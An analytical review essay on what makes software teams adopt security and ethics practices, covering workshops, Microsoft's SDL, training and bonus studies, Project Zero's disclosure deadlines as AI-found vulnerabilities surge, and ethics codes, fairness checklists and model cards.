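In *Interventions for Long Term Software Security*, Weir, Becker and colleagues tested workshops for teams without a security expert. They first asked 15 practitioners from 14 organisations how they had got developers to write safer software. Most stressed persuasion over orders, and one said that telling a team "you must do it this way" would never work.

The lead researcher then ran workshops at three organisations over about three months. In the first workshop, which took an hour and a half, developers played a game about attacks on software, meant to interest them in security. In the second, which was equally long, they listed who might attack their product and what the attackers would want, then discussed defences. Two one-hour follow-ups served mainly as reminders, and the series ended with another one-hour session. Weir, Blair and colleagues describe one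 of the three cases in *Light-touch Interventions to Improve Software Development Security*, and report that the facilitator was not a security expert and avoided phrases such as "it's essential that". Each organisation needed about 15 hours of the facilitator's time and between 24 and 58 hours of its team's.

That case involved a British company of about 50 people, whose product held sensitive management data for large organisations. Its developers had thought of security as improving their own code line by line. In the workshops they realised that some customers were competitors and might try to read each other's data. Soon a developer was checking that users could open only the records they were entitled to, which is the check missing from the order page. The team also added a tool that flags outside components with known vulnerabilities and began studying OWASP's ten main types of web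 vulnerability one at a time.

The second organisation was a tiny non-profit that gives young people work experience building software for charities. Its two managers and two student developers started with almost no security knowledge. They updated their antivirus software, made more backups, and wrote a list of threats for their next project and used it in code reviews.

The third team, at a multinational, already used most of the practices the workshops promoted. A reorganisation cut its sessions from six hours to four. Its members said they talked about security more, but Weir and colleagues found no change in the product or process that they could attribute to the workshops.

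### What the teams said a year later

About a year later, Weir and colleagues interviewed the leaders of the first two teams by phone. Nobody from the third team replied, and only one of the people originally interviewed there still worked for the company.

At the British company, the component checker was "very much embedded in our process", although the team had never cleared all its warnings. The team had stopped studying OWASP's list because it had no time to fix what developers found. It had also dropped a game in which one developer secretly planted flaws for reviewers to catch, after someone was accused of sabotage over an honest mistake. The non-profit had begun giving new students security training and a threat exercise, and had added a security box to its code review form.

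The practices that lasted had become part of work the teams already did, such as building the software or training new people. The OWASP study needed time that nobody had set aside.

Weir and colleagues write that their study "proves" that cheap workshops can bring long-term security improvements. Two leaders' accounts can't prove that, and the study had no comparison teams. The researchers acknowledge that they did not verify the reported changes or check whether the code became safer. The British company's technical leads were already keen on security and had considered studying OWASP's list before the workshops. Its customers also asked about security before every purchase, which would have put pressure on the team anyway.

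The permission check is the most convincing result because it followed from an idea that came up in the workshops. The method takes 15 hours of a facilitator's time, so other companies could reasonably try it on this evidence, provided they look at the code afterwards.

### After the consultants leave

In *Can security become a routine?*, Poller, Kocksch and colleagues (2017) followed a development group of about 15 people for 13 months to study what happened when it got expert help only once. Security consultants tested the group's product, reported its vulnerabilities and gave a training course.

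The team members came to understand security better, but they developed new features much as before and dealt with vulnerabilities separately, as part of their routine for stabilising the product. They agreed that something needed to change, but they defended the way of working that prevented change.

Weir and colleagues summarise two reasons why the new knowledge did not become routine. The group was under pressure to add features, and its way of organising work did not suit a goal like better security. A team can finish a task like "sort orders by date" and show it to a customer, but "make the product more secure" has no obvious end. The consultants' job was to challenge and teach the developers, not to advise them on changing their routines. Weir and colleagues also describe a project of 37 people that had a security test and a single workshop. The results were similarly discouraging.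 The consultant on that project pointed out problems but offered few solutions.

The workshops may have worked better because the facilitator kept coming back and let the teams choose their own solutions. But the studies also looked for change in different ways. Poller and colleagues watched people work, which tests routine better than a phone call does. If they had only interviewed the group's leader a year later, they might well have heard about improved understanding and repaired vulnerabilities and counted the visit a success.

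Even a security breach often has no lasting effect on priorities. Ryan, Roedig and Stol (2025), in *ImmediateShortTerm3MthsAfterThatLOL*, analysed survey answers from 863 developers who worked in organisations. About 45% of the breaches these developers reported had changed priorities only briefly or not at all. The paper's title is one developer's answer when asked whether a breach had improved security at work.

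### Microsoft's compulsory process

A company can also order its teams to work differently. Microsoft made its Security Development Lifecycle compulsory for most of its products in 2004. The lifecycle assigns security work to each stage of development, including training, threat modelling during design, static analysis of the code and a final security review that products must pass before release.

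Microsoft later reported that some products built this way had fewer known vulnerabilities after release than the versions they replaced. We would expect this if the process worked, but such counts can't prove that it did. *Measuring secure coding practice and culture*, by Ryan, Roedig and Stol, points out that software may have few known defects because nobody has attacked it yet or because nobody noticed the attacks, and it may have many because friendly hackers have searched it thoroughly.

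Suppose people find 100 vulnerabilities in one version of a program during its first year, and 50 in the next version during its first year. The new version may be safer, or fewer people may have used it and looked for flaws. If it is safer, the cause could be better programming tools, or engineers may have taken more care after embarrassing attacks on the old version. And if the process was the cause, the count doesn't show which of its steps helped. A fairer test would introduce the process in randomly chosen teams, then have the same testers spend equal time attacking each team's product.

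Few developers elsewhere seem to work under such a process. Weir and colleagues cite one survey in which 30% of 46 developers who specialised in secure software used a lifecycle of this kind, and another in which 2 of 40 developers did. In the 2025 analysis by Ryan and colleagues, only 23 of the 594 people who answered a question about security standards at work named Microsoft's lifecycle, and 272 said their workplace had none.

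The low uptake may only show that most companies never required a prescriptive process, though Weir and colleagues take it as a sign that developers resist such processes. In a study of 40 developers that they cite, all 13 whose companies required security tools said they used them. The sample is small and the evidence comes from interviews, but it suggests that a mandate can work when the task is simple and easy to check. A manager can see from the records whether a tool ran, but it is much harder to tell whether a team thought carefully about its threats or copied last year's document.

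### Time, training and management support

A compulsory process also takes time, and many of the 962 developers in the survey described earlier spent very little time on security. One respondent said that security bugs went into the correct tracking system, but "there is not enough time allocated" to check the fixes.

In Ryan, Roedig and Stol's *Training developers to code securely* (2024), 381 respondents had been offered training in security or privacy, and 220 of them described training in secure coding. Of these 220, 31 described training that was annual or a one-off. Ryan and colleagues count only 36 people whose training was both relevant to their work and at least monthly. The answers were short, so the number who had good training may be higher. At least five people had missed the training on offer, one because of "project pressures". Another respondent said that the course taught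 nothing new but let the company tell its clients that everyone took it.

Ryan and colleagues found no study whose main aim was to measure whether training makes code safer. They trace some of the pessimism about training to a coding contest. An online security course appeared to have a fairly large effect there, but the effect was not statistically significant (p = 0.086). The result is better described as inconclusive, though later papers treated it as evidence that training makes little difference. The study of prompts for AI tools mentioned earlier found fewer weaknesses after training, but it had no untrained group.

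In the 2025 analysis, 65% of developers reported a lot or a great deal of interest in writing secure code, but only 22% reported that much knowledge of it. 96% said they would probably raise a security concern with someone, and 79% of those who said whom they would tell named a manager. A manager who never has time for these concerns can therefore waste a lot of goodwill.

Ryan and colleagues also combined answers about support, available time and the team's priorities into a single score. The score correlated at 0.63 with the number of security practices at the workplace, and at only 0.28 with the developer's own interest in security. This fits the idea that the employer matters more than the individual. But the same people supplied all the answers, and someone who thinks well of their employer may rate everything favourably. The survey can't show that management support causes better practice,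 let alone safer code.

One respondent wrote that large technology companies usually see security as an obstacle that "stands in the way of promotion incentives". If engineers neglect security because their employers reward other work, rewarding security might help.

### Bonus points for fewer scanner findings

Rass, Pinzger and colleagues (2026), in *Security Incentivization*, tested such a reward on 84 software engineering students at the University of Klagenfurt in Austria. The students worked in 14 teams, each building a multiplayer game with an Android app and a server. The course had three stages, called sprints. Students could earn up to 20 bonus points, enough to raise their final mark by a full grade, and every member of a team received the same bonus.

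For eight teams, the bonus depended on the findings of three automatic scanners that the researchers used to measure security. For the other six, it depended on a general code quality tool. All the teams received the security scan reports, so the experiment tested the effect of the bonus rather than the effect of seeing the reports.

The researchers measured issue density, the number of reported issues per line of code. The security bonus depended on how far density fell from one sprint to the next, so a team that halved its density earned five of the ten points available for that sprint.

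The median density was 5 issues per 100 lines in the teams with the security bonus and 8 in the others. Rass and colleagues compared the groups with beta regression, a statistical model for values between 0 and 1, and found a significant difference (β = −0.396, p = 0.034). By the model's estimate, teams with the bonus averaged 6.8 issues per 100 lines, about 30% fewer than the 9.8 in the other teams.

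The apparent benefit of this small bonus was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.28) when the researchers also accounted for the sprint and for whether the code belonged to the app or the server. This doesn't show that the bonus failed, because the estimated difference was about the same size as before. But that estimate now applied only to servers in the first sprint, so it was based on much less data.

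The timing is a bigger problem, because the first sprint had no bonus. The averages below can be worked out from the researchers' models of how many issues and lines of code each group had.

| Issues per 100 lines | Sprint 1 (no bonus) | Sprint 2 | Sprint 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servers, quality bonus | 10.5 | 6.0 | 5.6 |
| Servers, security bonus | 2.6 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Apps, quality bonus | 21.7 | 13.4 | 11.3 |
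| Apps, security bonus | 10.2 | 6.3 | 8.7 |

The teams with the security bonus were already far ahead in the first sprint. Their relative lead then grew somewhat on the servers and shrank on the apps. The teams may have taken more care from the start because they knew a bonus was coming. But the researchers did not randomly assign the course sections to the two conditions, so the groups may have differed for other reasons. They had mostly different instructors, and the teams with the security bonus were larger on average.

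Rass and colleagues also cite the change in the servers' density between sprints. On average, the new density was 4.9 times the old one in the security group and 2.7 times in the other. They read the higher figure as a sign of greater effort, but by their own definition any ratio above 1 means that density rose. A few servers that went from almost no issues to a handful could produce such averages, so the figures don't show that the servers generally got worse. They don't show that the bonus helped either, and the difference between the groups was not significant.

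### Satisfying the scanner

Many of the issues had little to do with security. One of the three scanners, Detekt, checks the general quality of code written in Kotlin. In the researchers' trial run on four other student projects, it produced 139 of the 187 findings. Rass and colleagues counted such findings because untidy code can lead to vulnerabilities later. That is a reasonable argument, but it means a team could earn much of its security bonus by tidying its code.

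The scanner may also explain part of the results. All 14 apps were in Kotlin, while 11 of the 14 servers were in Java, which Detekt isn't designed to check. This is probably one reason Detekt found more issues in the apps. If most of the three Kotlin servers belonged to teams with the quality bonus, the difference in language could also explain much of the gap between the two groups' servers.

A team can also lower its issue density without removing any issues. If it has 20 issues in 1,000 lines and adds 1,000 lines of harmless, useless code, its density halves and it earns five points. It can also leave easy faults in the first version and collect the bonus for fixing them later. Rass and colleagues saw no obvious signs of such tricks in the records of code changes, but acknowledge that subtle ones would be hard to detect. Professional developers with money at stake would have more reason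 to try them.

A team can follow the scanner honestly and still fail to make its game secure. Suppose it has one day left and can either clear 30 minor warnings or make sure that players can't take over each other's accounts. The bonus pays for clearing the warnings, and the scan may not detect a missing permission check that allows account takeovers. To reward security more directly, a company could have people attack a sample of each team's work and base part of the bonus on what they find. Rass and colleagues did no such testing, so it is unclear whether the games with fewer issues were harder to break into.

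## Outside security testers and the 90-day repair deadline

A company can pay outsiders to try to break into its product. This is the closest thing in ordinary software to red-teaming an AI model, and both protect users only if engineers repair the flaws that testers find. Project Zero, a team at Google, looks for flaws in other companies' software as well as Google's own. It gives the vendor (the company or project that makes the software) 90 days to repair a flaw, then publishes it even if it hasn't been repaired. In figures that Project Zero (2019) updated in July 2025, vendors had repaired about 97% of the flaws by the deadline or within a two-week extension.

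### From a finding to a repair

In a penetration test, a company and its testers agree on what to attack and for how long. The testers then hand over a list of findings, each with a severity rating, and may retest after the repairs. In a bug bounty, the company invites anyone to report flaws and pays for the valid ones. Project Zero looks for flaws in companies' products without being invited.

Rivera Pérez, Tjin Tjoen Jin and colleagues (2026), in *People were not happy when admitting mistakes*, interviewed 18 security professionals at 15 organisations about what happens to such reports. Suppose an outsider tells a shop that its order page shows other people's purchases. Someone at the shop acknowledges the report and checks that it makes sense. The security staff then try to reproduce the flaw, judge how serious it is and ask the developers to repair it. A financial company in Spain estimated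 that 100 of the 2,000 outside reports it received each year were valid, so a valid report can wait a long time behind invalid ones.

Severity is a common source of disagreement. One interviewee said that a flaw with the maximum score of 10 on the standard scale "could be 0 in our case", depending on how the company used the affected component. That can be true, but busy developers also have an incentive to believe it.

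Even when everyone agrees that a flaw is serious, nobody may have time to repair it. For *You've Got Your Nice List of Bugs, Now What?* (2020), Alomar, Wijesekera and colleagues interviewed 53 people who find or manage vulnerabilities and concluded that organisations often struggle with repairs. They also found that problems with trust, communication, funding and staffing hindered the search for flaws. To address the repair problem, Microsoft gave its Azure cloud service a "green team" in 2016 to fix the serious and recurring flaws that its attackers find.

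A repair can also be incomplete. AppSec Labs, a testing firm, checked 1,237 fixes and found 337 that blocked the testers' attack but left the flaw in place. The developers had no way to notice the remaining flaw, because the attack in the report no longer worked. The firm has an interest in selling retests, so its figure is weak evidence of how common incomplete fixes are. Pulse Security's *After the Report is Delivered* describes a related failure at Manage My Health, a patient portal. Testers there had regularly found the same type of bug in different places, and the eventual breach exploited another instance of it.

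Testing firms' repair statistics depend heavily on how they count. Cobalt, which sells penetration tests, gets a fix rate of 86% from its data if every customer counts equally, and about 50% if it pools all the high-risk findings. Suppose nine companies have ten findings each and repair nine, while a tenth company has 200 and repairs 60. The typical company repairs 90% of its findings, but the ten companies together repair only 49%.

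Rivera Pérez and colleagues cite a more independent source, a study by van Hove and colleagues in which the researchers themselves reported flaws to organisations. Organisations with a formal policy for handling reports did better than those without one, but they still left about half of the flaws unanswered or unresolved after 90 days.

### Project Zero's record

For more than a decade before Project Zero, Google's researchers let vendors decide when to publish security flaws. Many repairs took over six months, and some flaws were never fixed. The researchers later settled on a 90-day deadline, close to the 12 weeks that UK inspectors give the owners of inaccessible websites.

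Project Zero's *90+30 policy* sets out the rules that applied from 2021 until November 2026. If the vendor released a repair within 90 days, Project Zero published the details of the flaw 30 days after the release, so that users had time to install the repair. Otherwise it published on day 90. A vendor that expected to finish within another 14 days could ask for an extension. If attackers were already using the flaw, the vendor had only seven days. Google made an exception and extended the deadline in 10 of 2,103 cases.

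Between February 2015, when the extension became available, and July 2025, Project Zero counted 1,927 flaws. Vendors repaired 1,629 of them (85%) within 90 days and 238 (12%) during the extension. Project Zero published the other 60 (3%) without a repair. These figures leave out reports that the vendor declined to act on, but there are few of those. Schoen (2022), a member of the team, counted 14 among 376 reports made between 2019 and 2021. Schoen also compared vendors over the same three years:

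| Vendor | Flaws repaired | Within 90 days | Later than the extension | Average days to repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linux | 25 | 96% | 4% | 25 |
| Google | 56 | 95% | 2% | 44 |
| Apple | 84 | 87% | 5% | 69 |
| Microsoft | 80 | 76% | 5% | 83 |
| Oracle | 7 | 43% | 57% | 109 |
| All, including others | 346 | 85% | 5% | 61 |

Much of the delay comes after an engineer has written the repair. This is easiest to see in browsers with public source code, because anyone can check when the repair enters the code. Google's Chrome took 5 days on average to add a repair to its code and another 25 to release the new version. WebKit, the engine in Apple's browser, took 12 days and then another 61. Schoen suspects that Microsoft's times are long partly because it releases security updates once a month. A deadline that runs from report to release therefore puts pressure on the managers who control the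 release schedule as well as on engineers.

### Did the deadline make vendors faster?

Project Zero attributes its results to the deadline, and says that one vendor became 40% faster at repairs over seven years and another doubled the frequency of its security updates. But it gave every vendor a deadline, so there is no control group. Its reports also go mostly to large companies with security teams and a reputation to protect, and they include a detailed technical description and often a suggested repair. Schoen acknowledges that vendors may treat these reports differently from others.

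The trend between 2019 and 2021 is poor evidence that the deadline speeds up repairs. The average repair time fell from 67 days to 52, but the deadline was 90 days throughout. About two thirds of the fall came from vendors with fewer reports, which Schoen groups as "others". Their average dropped from 63 days to 29, but Project Zero may have been testing different products by 2021. If Apple, Microsoft, Google and Linux had each received the same share of reports in both years, their combined average would have fallen only from 68 days to 62.

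Project Zero's *reporting transparency 2025* lists 12 Windows flaws that Microsoft repaired, all between 75 and 103 days after Project Zero reported them. This clustering around the 90-day deadline suggests that Microsoft plans its work to meet it. It doesn't show that the repairs would have taken longer without a deadline, since people also let a job expand to fill the time available. Microsoft has made faster repairs, fixing one Windows flaw in 8 days and another in 19 in 2026.

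Google's own record suggests that the threat of publication is not always enough. Project Zero's *reporting transparency* continues the list for 2026. Together the lists contain 84 reports, made since June 2025, that vendors had repaired or left unrepaired for more than 90 days by the time the deadline had expired for every report in their group. Seventeen concerned Google products, and for nine of these Google took more than 104 days or had still not repaired the flaw when Project Zero last updated the list. The same was true of only two of the 67 reports to other vendors. Three flaws in BigWave, a Google component, took about 200 days to repair.

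There may be a technical reason. Willis (2025), also of Project Zero, explains that the team now concentrates on chips, drivers and similar components, where one company often has to write the repair and another has to build it into a product. But Samsung also makes phones, and it usually finished its repairs in time. Project Zero does publish Google's missed deadlines along with those of other companies.

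Vendors may speed up these repairs by delaying others. Project Zero acknowledges that some vendors have put its reports ahead of reports without a deadline. If the flaws left waiting were more serious, users could be worse off even as Project Zero's statistics improved.

The deadline probably made repairs faster. The gap between 97% and van Hove's half is too large to ignore, even though the vendors and flaws differed, and it fits Google's experience before it had deadlines. But these data can't show how many days the deadline saved. Project Zero could find out by giving a random half of its next reports 60 days and the rest 90, then comparing repair times and checking whether the vendors' other security work had slowed.

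### The risk of publishing an unrepaired flaw

The obvious objection to the deadline is that it hurts users when a vendor misses it, because attackers then get a description of a flaw that users can't fix. For this reason, before deadlines became common, many people in the industry thought the vendor should always choose the disclosure date.

Project Zero replies that publishing a few unrepaired flaws makes little difference to attackers in the short term. Its reports usually describe one part of what an attack needs, and anyone skilled enough to supply the rest could probably find another flaw to use instead. It also says that a repair usually follows soon after a missed deadline, and that attackers sometimes already know about the flaw, so secrecy protects users less than it seems to. It weighs this small risk against the benefit of faster repairs for everyone.

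This argument is reasonable when vendors miss few deadlines and repair flaws soon after the ones they miss. But Project Zero doesn't publish the data behind its claims about attackers, and its 2026 list casts some doubt on the claim about prompt repairs. On 3 November, four flaws in Google's Pixel phones were more than three months past their deadlines.

Since July 2025, Project Zero has published the vendor's name, the product and the deadline within about a week of reporting a flaw. The security specialist Bruce Schneier (2025), in *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*, liked the extra pressure on vendors but pointed out that Google benefits when people lose confidence in its competitors' products. The team's strict rules give some protection against favouritism in when it publishes, but not in which products it examines.

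Project Zero also said that such an announcement would not help attackers, because it contained no technical details. That claim is less convincing now than it was in 2025. In *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, Schneier (2026) quotes a programmer whose AI agents found a flaw after being told only roughly what it concerned. An announcement that names a product reveals less than those agents were told, but it still shows attackers which product to examine.

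### What happened when AI found the flaws

*Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that the number of vulnerabilities publicly disclosed in 2026 passed 100,000 on 13 November, more than double the total for all of 2025. *Disclosed CVEs* (Emberson, 2026) counts about 1,300 serious vulnerabilities from notable organisations in June, roughly 3.5 times the monthly record before Anthropic announced its Claude Mythos Preview model in April.

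Project Zero's reports increased too, from 39 in the last seven months of 2025 to 107 in 2026 up to the start of November, with more than half of the 107 made since 25 August. Vendors have kept up reasonably well so far. Among reports whose 90 days had run out, the median repair time was about 76 days in 2025 and about 70 in 2026, counting unrepaired flaws as slower than the median. It is too early to judge how vendors are handling the reports made since 25 August, because most of those deadlines had not arrived when Project Zero updated its list of reports.

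Open-source projects, which often depend on volunteers, have had a harder time. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of the flaws that its models find in their code:

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to projects | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects affected | 281 | 680 |
| Known to be repaired | 97 | 629 |
| Share repaired | 6% | 12% |

The May figures come from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026). The 12% figure is unfair to the maintainers, because they had received many of the reports only recently. But by November, every report in the May column was more than five months old. Even if all 629 repairs were for those reports, the projects would have repaired only 39% of them.

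Maintainers may have made some of the missing repairs without Anthropic knowing, and some reports were probably wrong. Outside security firms confirmed 94% of the findings they reviewed, but Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 findings to maintainers without that check. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) says that the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 reports from a newer Anthropic service that skips human review. VulnCheck sells its own vulnerability data and is openly hostile to the project, so the example it chose may be unrepresentative.

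Checking possible flaws has become the bottleneck for both security testers and software maintainers. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that the company's models had found over 29,000 possible flaws by October, and that people had reviewed about 6,000 of them. In *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* (2026), Valsorda, who once led security for the Go programming language, argues that maintainers can now run the models themselves, so an outsider's report saves them little work unless they already trust the sender.

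Anthropic also had a 90-day deadline, but did not always enforce it. Its *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) reports that some serious flaws had passed the deadline without being published, and gives their maintainers 30 more days. This may partly explain the low repair rate, since a maintainer with hundreds of reports has little reason to rush to meet a deadline that isn't enforced. But Project Zero's vendors also have far more staff and received far fewer reports each, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of enforcement.

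### Shorter deadlines from 2027

Both organisations have responded by shortening their deadlines. From January 2027 Anthropic will allow 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for others, with more time where a repair is unusually hard to deploy. Project Zero announced on 13 November 2026 that it will publish after 90 days for now, after 60 from February 2027 and after 30 from January 2028 (Silvanovich, 2026, *Policy and Disclosure*). The argument is that attackers with AI are now more likely to find the same flaw during the wait, and can work out a flaw from its repair almost immediately.

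AI weakens the case for secrecy, but it also weakens Project Zero's old reply to the objection that publishing flaws endangers users. That reply assumed that turning a published report into an attack took a lot of work. Silvanovich still sees some short-term benefit in delay, so the deadline will shrink in stages. Vendors warned the team that a sudden change would expose users while vendors were still improving their processes. They also feared that developers would repair the flaws Project Zero reported before more serious ones, or would give up on a deadline they thought impossible.

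Hurried repairs can cause new problems. Project Zero used to publish as soon as a vendor released a repair, but in 2020 it began waiting the full 90 days. ITPro's *Google’s Project Zero rolls out automatic 90-day disclosures* reports that Project Zero was concerned about companies "papering over the cracks". In November 2026, outages hit Microsoft, Apple, JPMorgan Chase and two American government agencies within about a week, and Hendrix and Faler cite reporting that links the outages to rushed security updates.

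The new rule does remove one reason to release a bad repair. Until now, a vendor that released a repair by day 90 gained up to 30 more days before publication, and Project Zero often had to argue with vendors about whether a flaw was really repaired. Project Zero will now publish on the same day whether or not the vendor has released a repair. A careful vendor has to finish earlier than before, because a repair released on day 89 leaves users one day to install it.

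## Ethics codes, checklists and model documentation in machine-learning teams

It is harder to prove that a hiring model treats applicants unfairly than that an order page leaks customers' purchases, partly because people disagree about what fairness requires. Professional bodies and employers have therefore often asked engineers to think about possible harms themselves, using ethics codes, checklists and documents that describe a model's limits. There is little evidence that any of these has changed what engineers build.

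### Testing a code of ethics

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body, says its code of ethics should serve as a basis for ethical decisions. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested whether the code changes decisions among 63 software engineering students and 105 American developers with at least five years of experience. They asked everyone to imagine starting work as a lead developer at a fictional company. They told 90 participants, chosen at random, that strong ethical standards were the backbone of the company's culture, and told the other 78 that the backbone was the ACM code, showing them a short version with a link to the full text.

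In each of 11 scenarios, participants then chose between two actions or said they were unsure. Seven of the scenarios came from questions programmers had posted online, on subjects such as collecting users' data and being honest with customers. In one scenario, the developer could copy data to a personal hard drive to work at home, or stay late at the office. In another, participants decided whether they would write software that cheats an official test, as Volkswagen's diesel cars did with emissions tests.

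The ethics code made no statistically significant difference in any scenario, for students or professionals. The published counts imply that 21 of the 49 professionals who saw the code were willing to write the cheating software, compared with 21 of the 56 who didn't.

This result rules out an effect as large as that of prompting, which raised the share of students who stored passwords securely by 60 percentage points. But the study could easily have missed a smaller effect. In the scenario about reporting a problem, 71% of professionals with the code chose the first option, compared with 59% of those without it. A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −6 to +31 points, so the code may have had no effect or a substantial one.

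The comparison group had also heard that the company cared about ethics, so the experiment compares the code with a plain appeal to ethics and can't show what effect a code would have at a company that never mentions the subject. Each scenario also stated the decision and listed the options, whereas at work a developer may start collecting users' locations without noticing that there is a decision to make. And participants only said what they would do, which was a poor guide to behaviour in the password experiments.

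McNamara and colleagues found, without looking for it, that none of the 19 students who mentioned the Volkswagen scandal would write the cheating software, compared with 12 of the other 44. They suggest that well-known cases might influence developers more than a code of ethics does. That is plausible, but the students who recognised the story may already have been more interested in ethics, or may have guessed which answer the researchers wanted.

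### A checklist for fairness

Codes of ethics are too general to guide a team's daily decisions, so some organisations have written checklists. Madaio, Stark and colleagues designed one with 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies (*Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI*, 2020). They interviewed 14 people, then held workshops in which participants commented on a draft and marked the items that would be easy or difficult for their teams.

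The checklist covers six stages of a project, from the first idea to changes after launch. Teams are meant to look for harms such as stereotyping and define their own fairness criteria, but the checklist has no pass mark. Some participants had worried about pass marks, and one said a required number would be "easy to game, without making things more fair". Another recalled people who had ticked every item on a security checklist and wrongly thought their software was safe.

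Participants also doubted that they would have time to use the checklist properly. One said, "I get paid to go fast", and explained that competitors released something new every week. Managers often gained more from appearing to do the right thing than from doing it. People who raised fairness problems risked annoying their colleagues, and some feared for their careers.

Most participants still liked the idea, because an official step would give them permission to raise a problem. One said that when a team has too much to do, "the first things to go are the ones that aren't official processes". Several compared fairness with accessibility, where formal checks had made it easier to speak up. Teams at one company had at first released products with accessibility faults, but now held such products back. Participants thought fairness would get the same treatment only if senior managers demanded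 it.

Some participants wanted fairness to count towards their team's performance targets, since work that doesn't improve a target is hard to justify. One suggested showing a vice president a red, yellow or green rating for each product manager every quarter. But other participants expected teams to game ratings like this. The rating would be more trustworthy if someone outside the team tested the product.

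Madaio and colleagues recorded what people expected of a fairness checklist, but not what happened when teams used one. *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize*, a follow-up by Madaio, Chen and colleagues, looks at how practitioners adapt the checklist to their own products. In code review, security checklists added little to a one-sentence instruction, and the same could be true of fairness checklists. But a fairness checklist might still help by making it somebody's job to ask an awkward question. Madaio and colleagues cite research in which surgical checklists made nurses feel more able to raise safety concerns.

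### What developers leave out of model cards

A model card is a short document that describes what a model is for, what data it learned from, how well it performed in tests and where it may fail. Researchers at Google proposed the format in 2019, and Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models, adopted it. Developers write the cards themselves, and the site doesn't check their content before publication.

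In *What's documented in AI?* (2024), Liang, Rajani and colleagues examined all 74,970 models on Hugging Face in October 2022. Only 32,111 (43%) had a model card, but those models accounted for 90% of downloads. The researchers searched each card for keywords to see which sections the developer had filled in.

| Section | All cards | 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74% | 81% |
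| Limitations | 17% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15% | 47% |
| Environmental impact | 2% | 9% |

Developers mostly described how they had trained the model, which they already knew. They would have had to look for its limitations to write about them.

Only 639 model cards had a section on environmental impact, and 542 of those got it from tools that train a model and fill in part of the card automatically. This works like a safe default, but only for facts that software can measure or estimate, such as the carbon emissions from training. The tools can't easily identify who might misuse the model.

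A Hugging Face employee wrote basic model cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, taking about 40 minutes on each. Liang and colleagues compared these models' downloads in the three weeks before and after the cards were added with those of 92 similar models. In one batch of 16 models, downloads rose by 29%, while the comparison group showed no significant change. In the other batch, of 26 models, downloads rose by about 2% in both groups. It is therefore unclear whether documenting a model attracts more users.

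### Counts from 2025 and 2026

More models have cards now, but the cards contain little about risk. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) found cards for 67% of the models on Hugging Face, with a median length of 238 words. *RiskRAG* (2025), which used 450,000 cards, reports that only 14% mentioned risks, and that 96% of those had risk text copied from a small set of other cards. These figures imply that about one card in 180 had original text about risks. Copying can be reasonable when a model is a slightly altered version of another, but the alteration may have introduced new risks.

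In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied the 500 most downloaded models in January 2026. All but two had a model card, and 75% of the 500 had safety-specific fields. However, these fields often contained only a general warning that the model might produce harmful content, with no description of how anyone had tested the model.

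Among these 500 models, the number of downloads barely predicted how much safety and governance content a model's card contained. The developer's identity was a better predictor. For example, Meta's and Google's cards contained more safety-related terms than those for Alibaba's Qwen models. This suggests that company policy matters more than user demand, although counting terms is a crude way to judge a document.

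In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) used an automatic tool to extract documentation for 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads each. On average, the tool found 19.5% of the model-card information it searched for. The true share is probably higher, since a tool that fills in fixed fields can miss information in ordinary paragraphs. These figures do not cover the much longer safety reports that AI companies publish on their most capable models.

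### Reminders while the developer is working

*Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation* (Bhat, Coursey and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 132 model documents from Hugging Face, GitHub and companies. About 35% discussed ethics or bias, and fewer than 10% described what the developers had done about it. In one model card, the company said only that it had tried to avoid bias by leaving out demographic data. This doesn't rule out bias, since a postcode can reveal a lot about a person's background. If developers forget about ethics while they are building a model, a reminder at that stage might work better than a form they fill in afterwards.

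The researchers then built DocML, an add-on for the notebooks where data scientists write and run code. It shows the sections of a model card beside the code, explains what belongs in each and links to good examples. When the user exports the card, DocML flags any empty sections.

Bhat and colleagues randomly gave DocML, a documentation tool, to eight of 16 participants. They asked all 16 to improve a poor model card, then build a new model and document it. Three of the eight with DocML wrote about ethics, compared with none of the eight without it. If the tool had no effect, a gap that large would still arise by chance about one time in five. The poor model card contradicted the code in three places, and each group corrected about 40% of these errors, so the tool didn't help people find mistakes.

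The researchers acknowledge that a laboratory study is a poor test of reminders, because they had just told both groups about model cards. A better test would add the reminders for a random half of a company's teams and check the teams' cards some months later. It should also check the models, since a developer can write that a model uses people's race and then release it unchanged. Some app developers similarly corrected a privacy label but not the app.

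### Impact statements at a research conference

In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, began requiring authors to write about the broader impact of their research, including possible harms. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021) analysed a sample of these statements. Authors wrote about subjects including bias, privacy, jobs and the environment, and varied in how specific and how certain they were.

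The conference replaced the statement with a checklist in 2021. Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2022), who collected all the 2020 statements for *AI Ethics Statements*, concluded that a requirement like this needs the right incentives and clear guidance. Authors submitted the statement with a finished paper, so it could do little to change that research, though it may have influenced what some of them worked on next.

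### When engineers object

These interventions all help engineers notice or describe a problem, but engineers who notice one may be unable to act on it. For *It's about power* (2023), Widder, Zhen and colleagues surveyed 115 people about their ethical concerns with software they had been asked to work on, and interviewed 21 of them. The most common concerns were military uses, privacy, advertising and surveillance.

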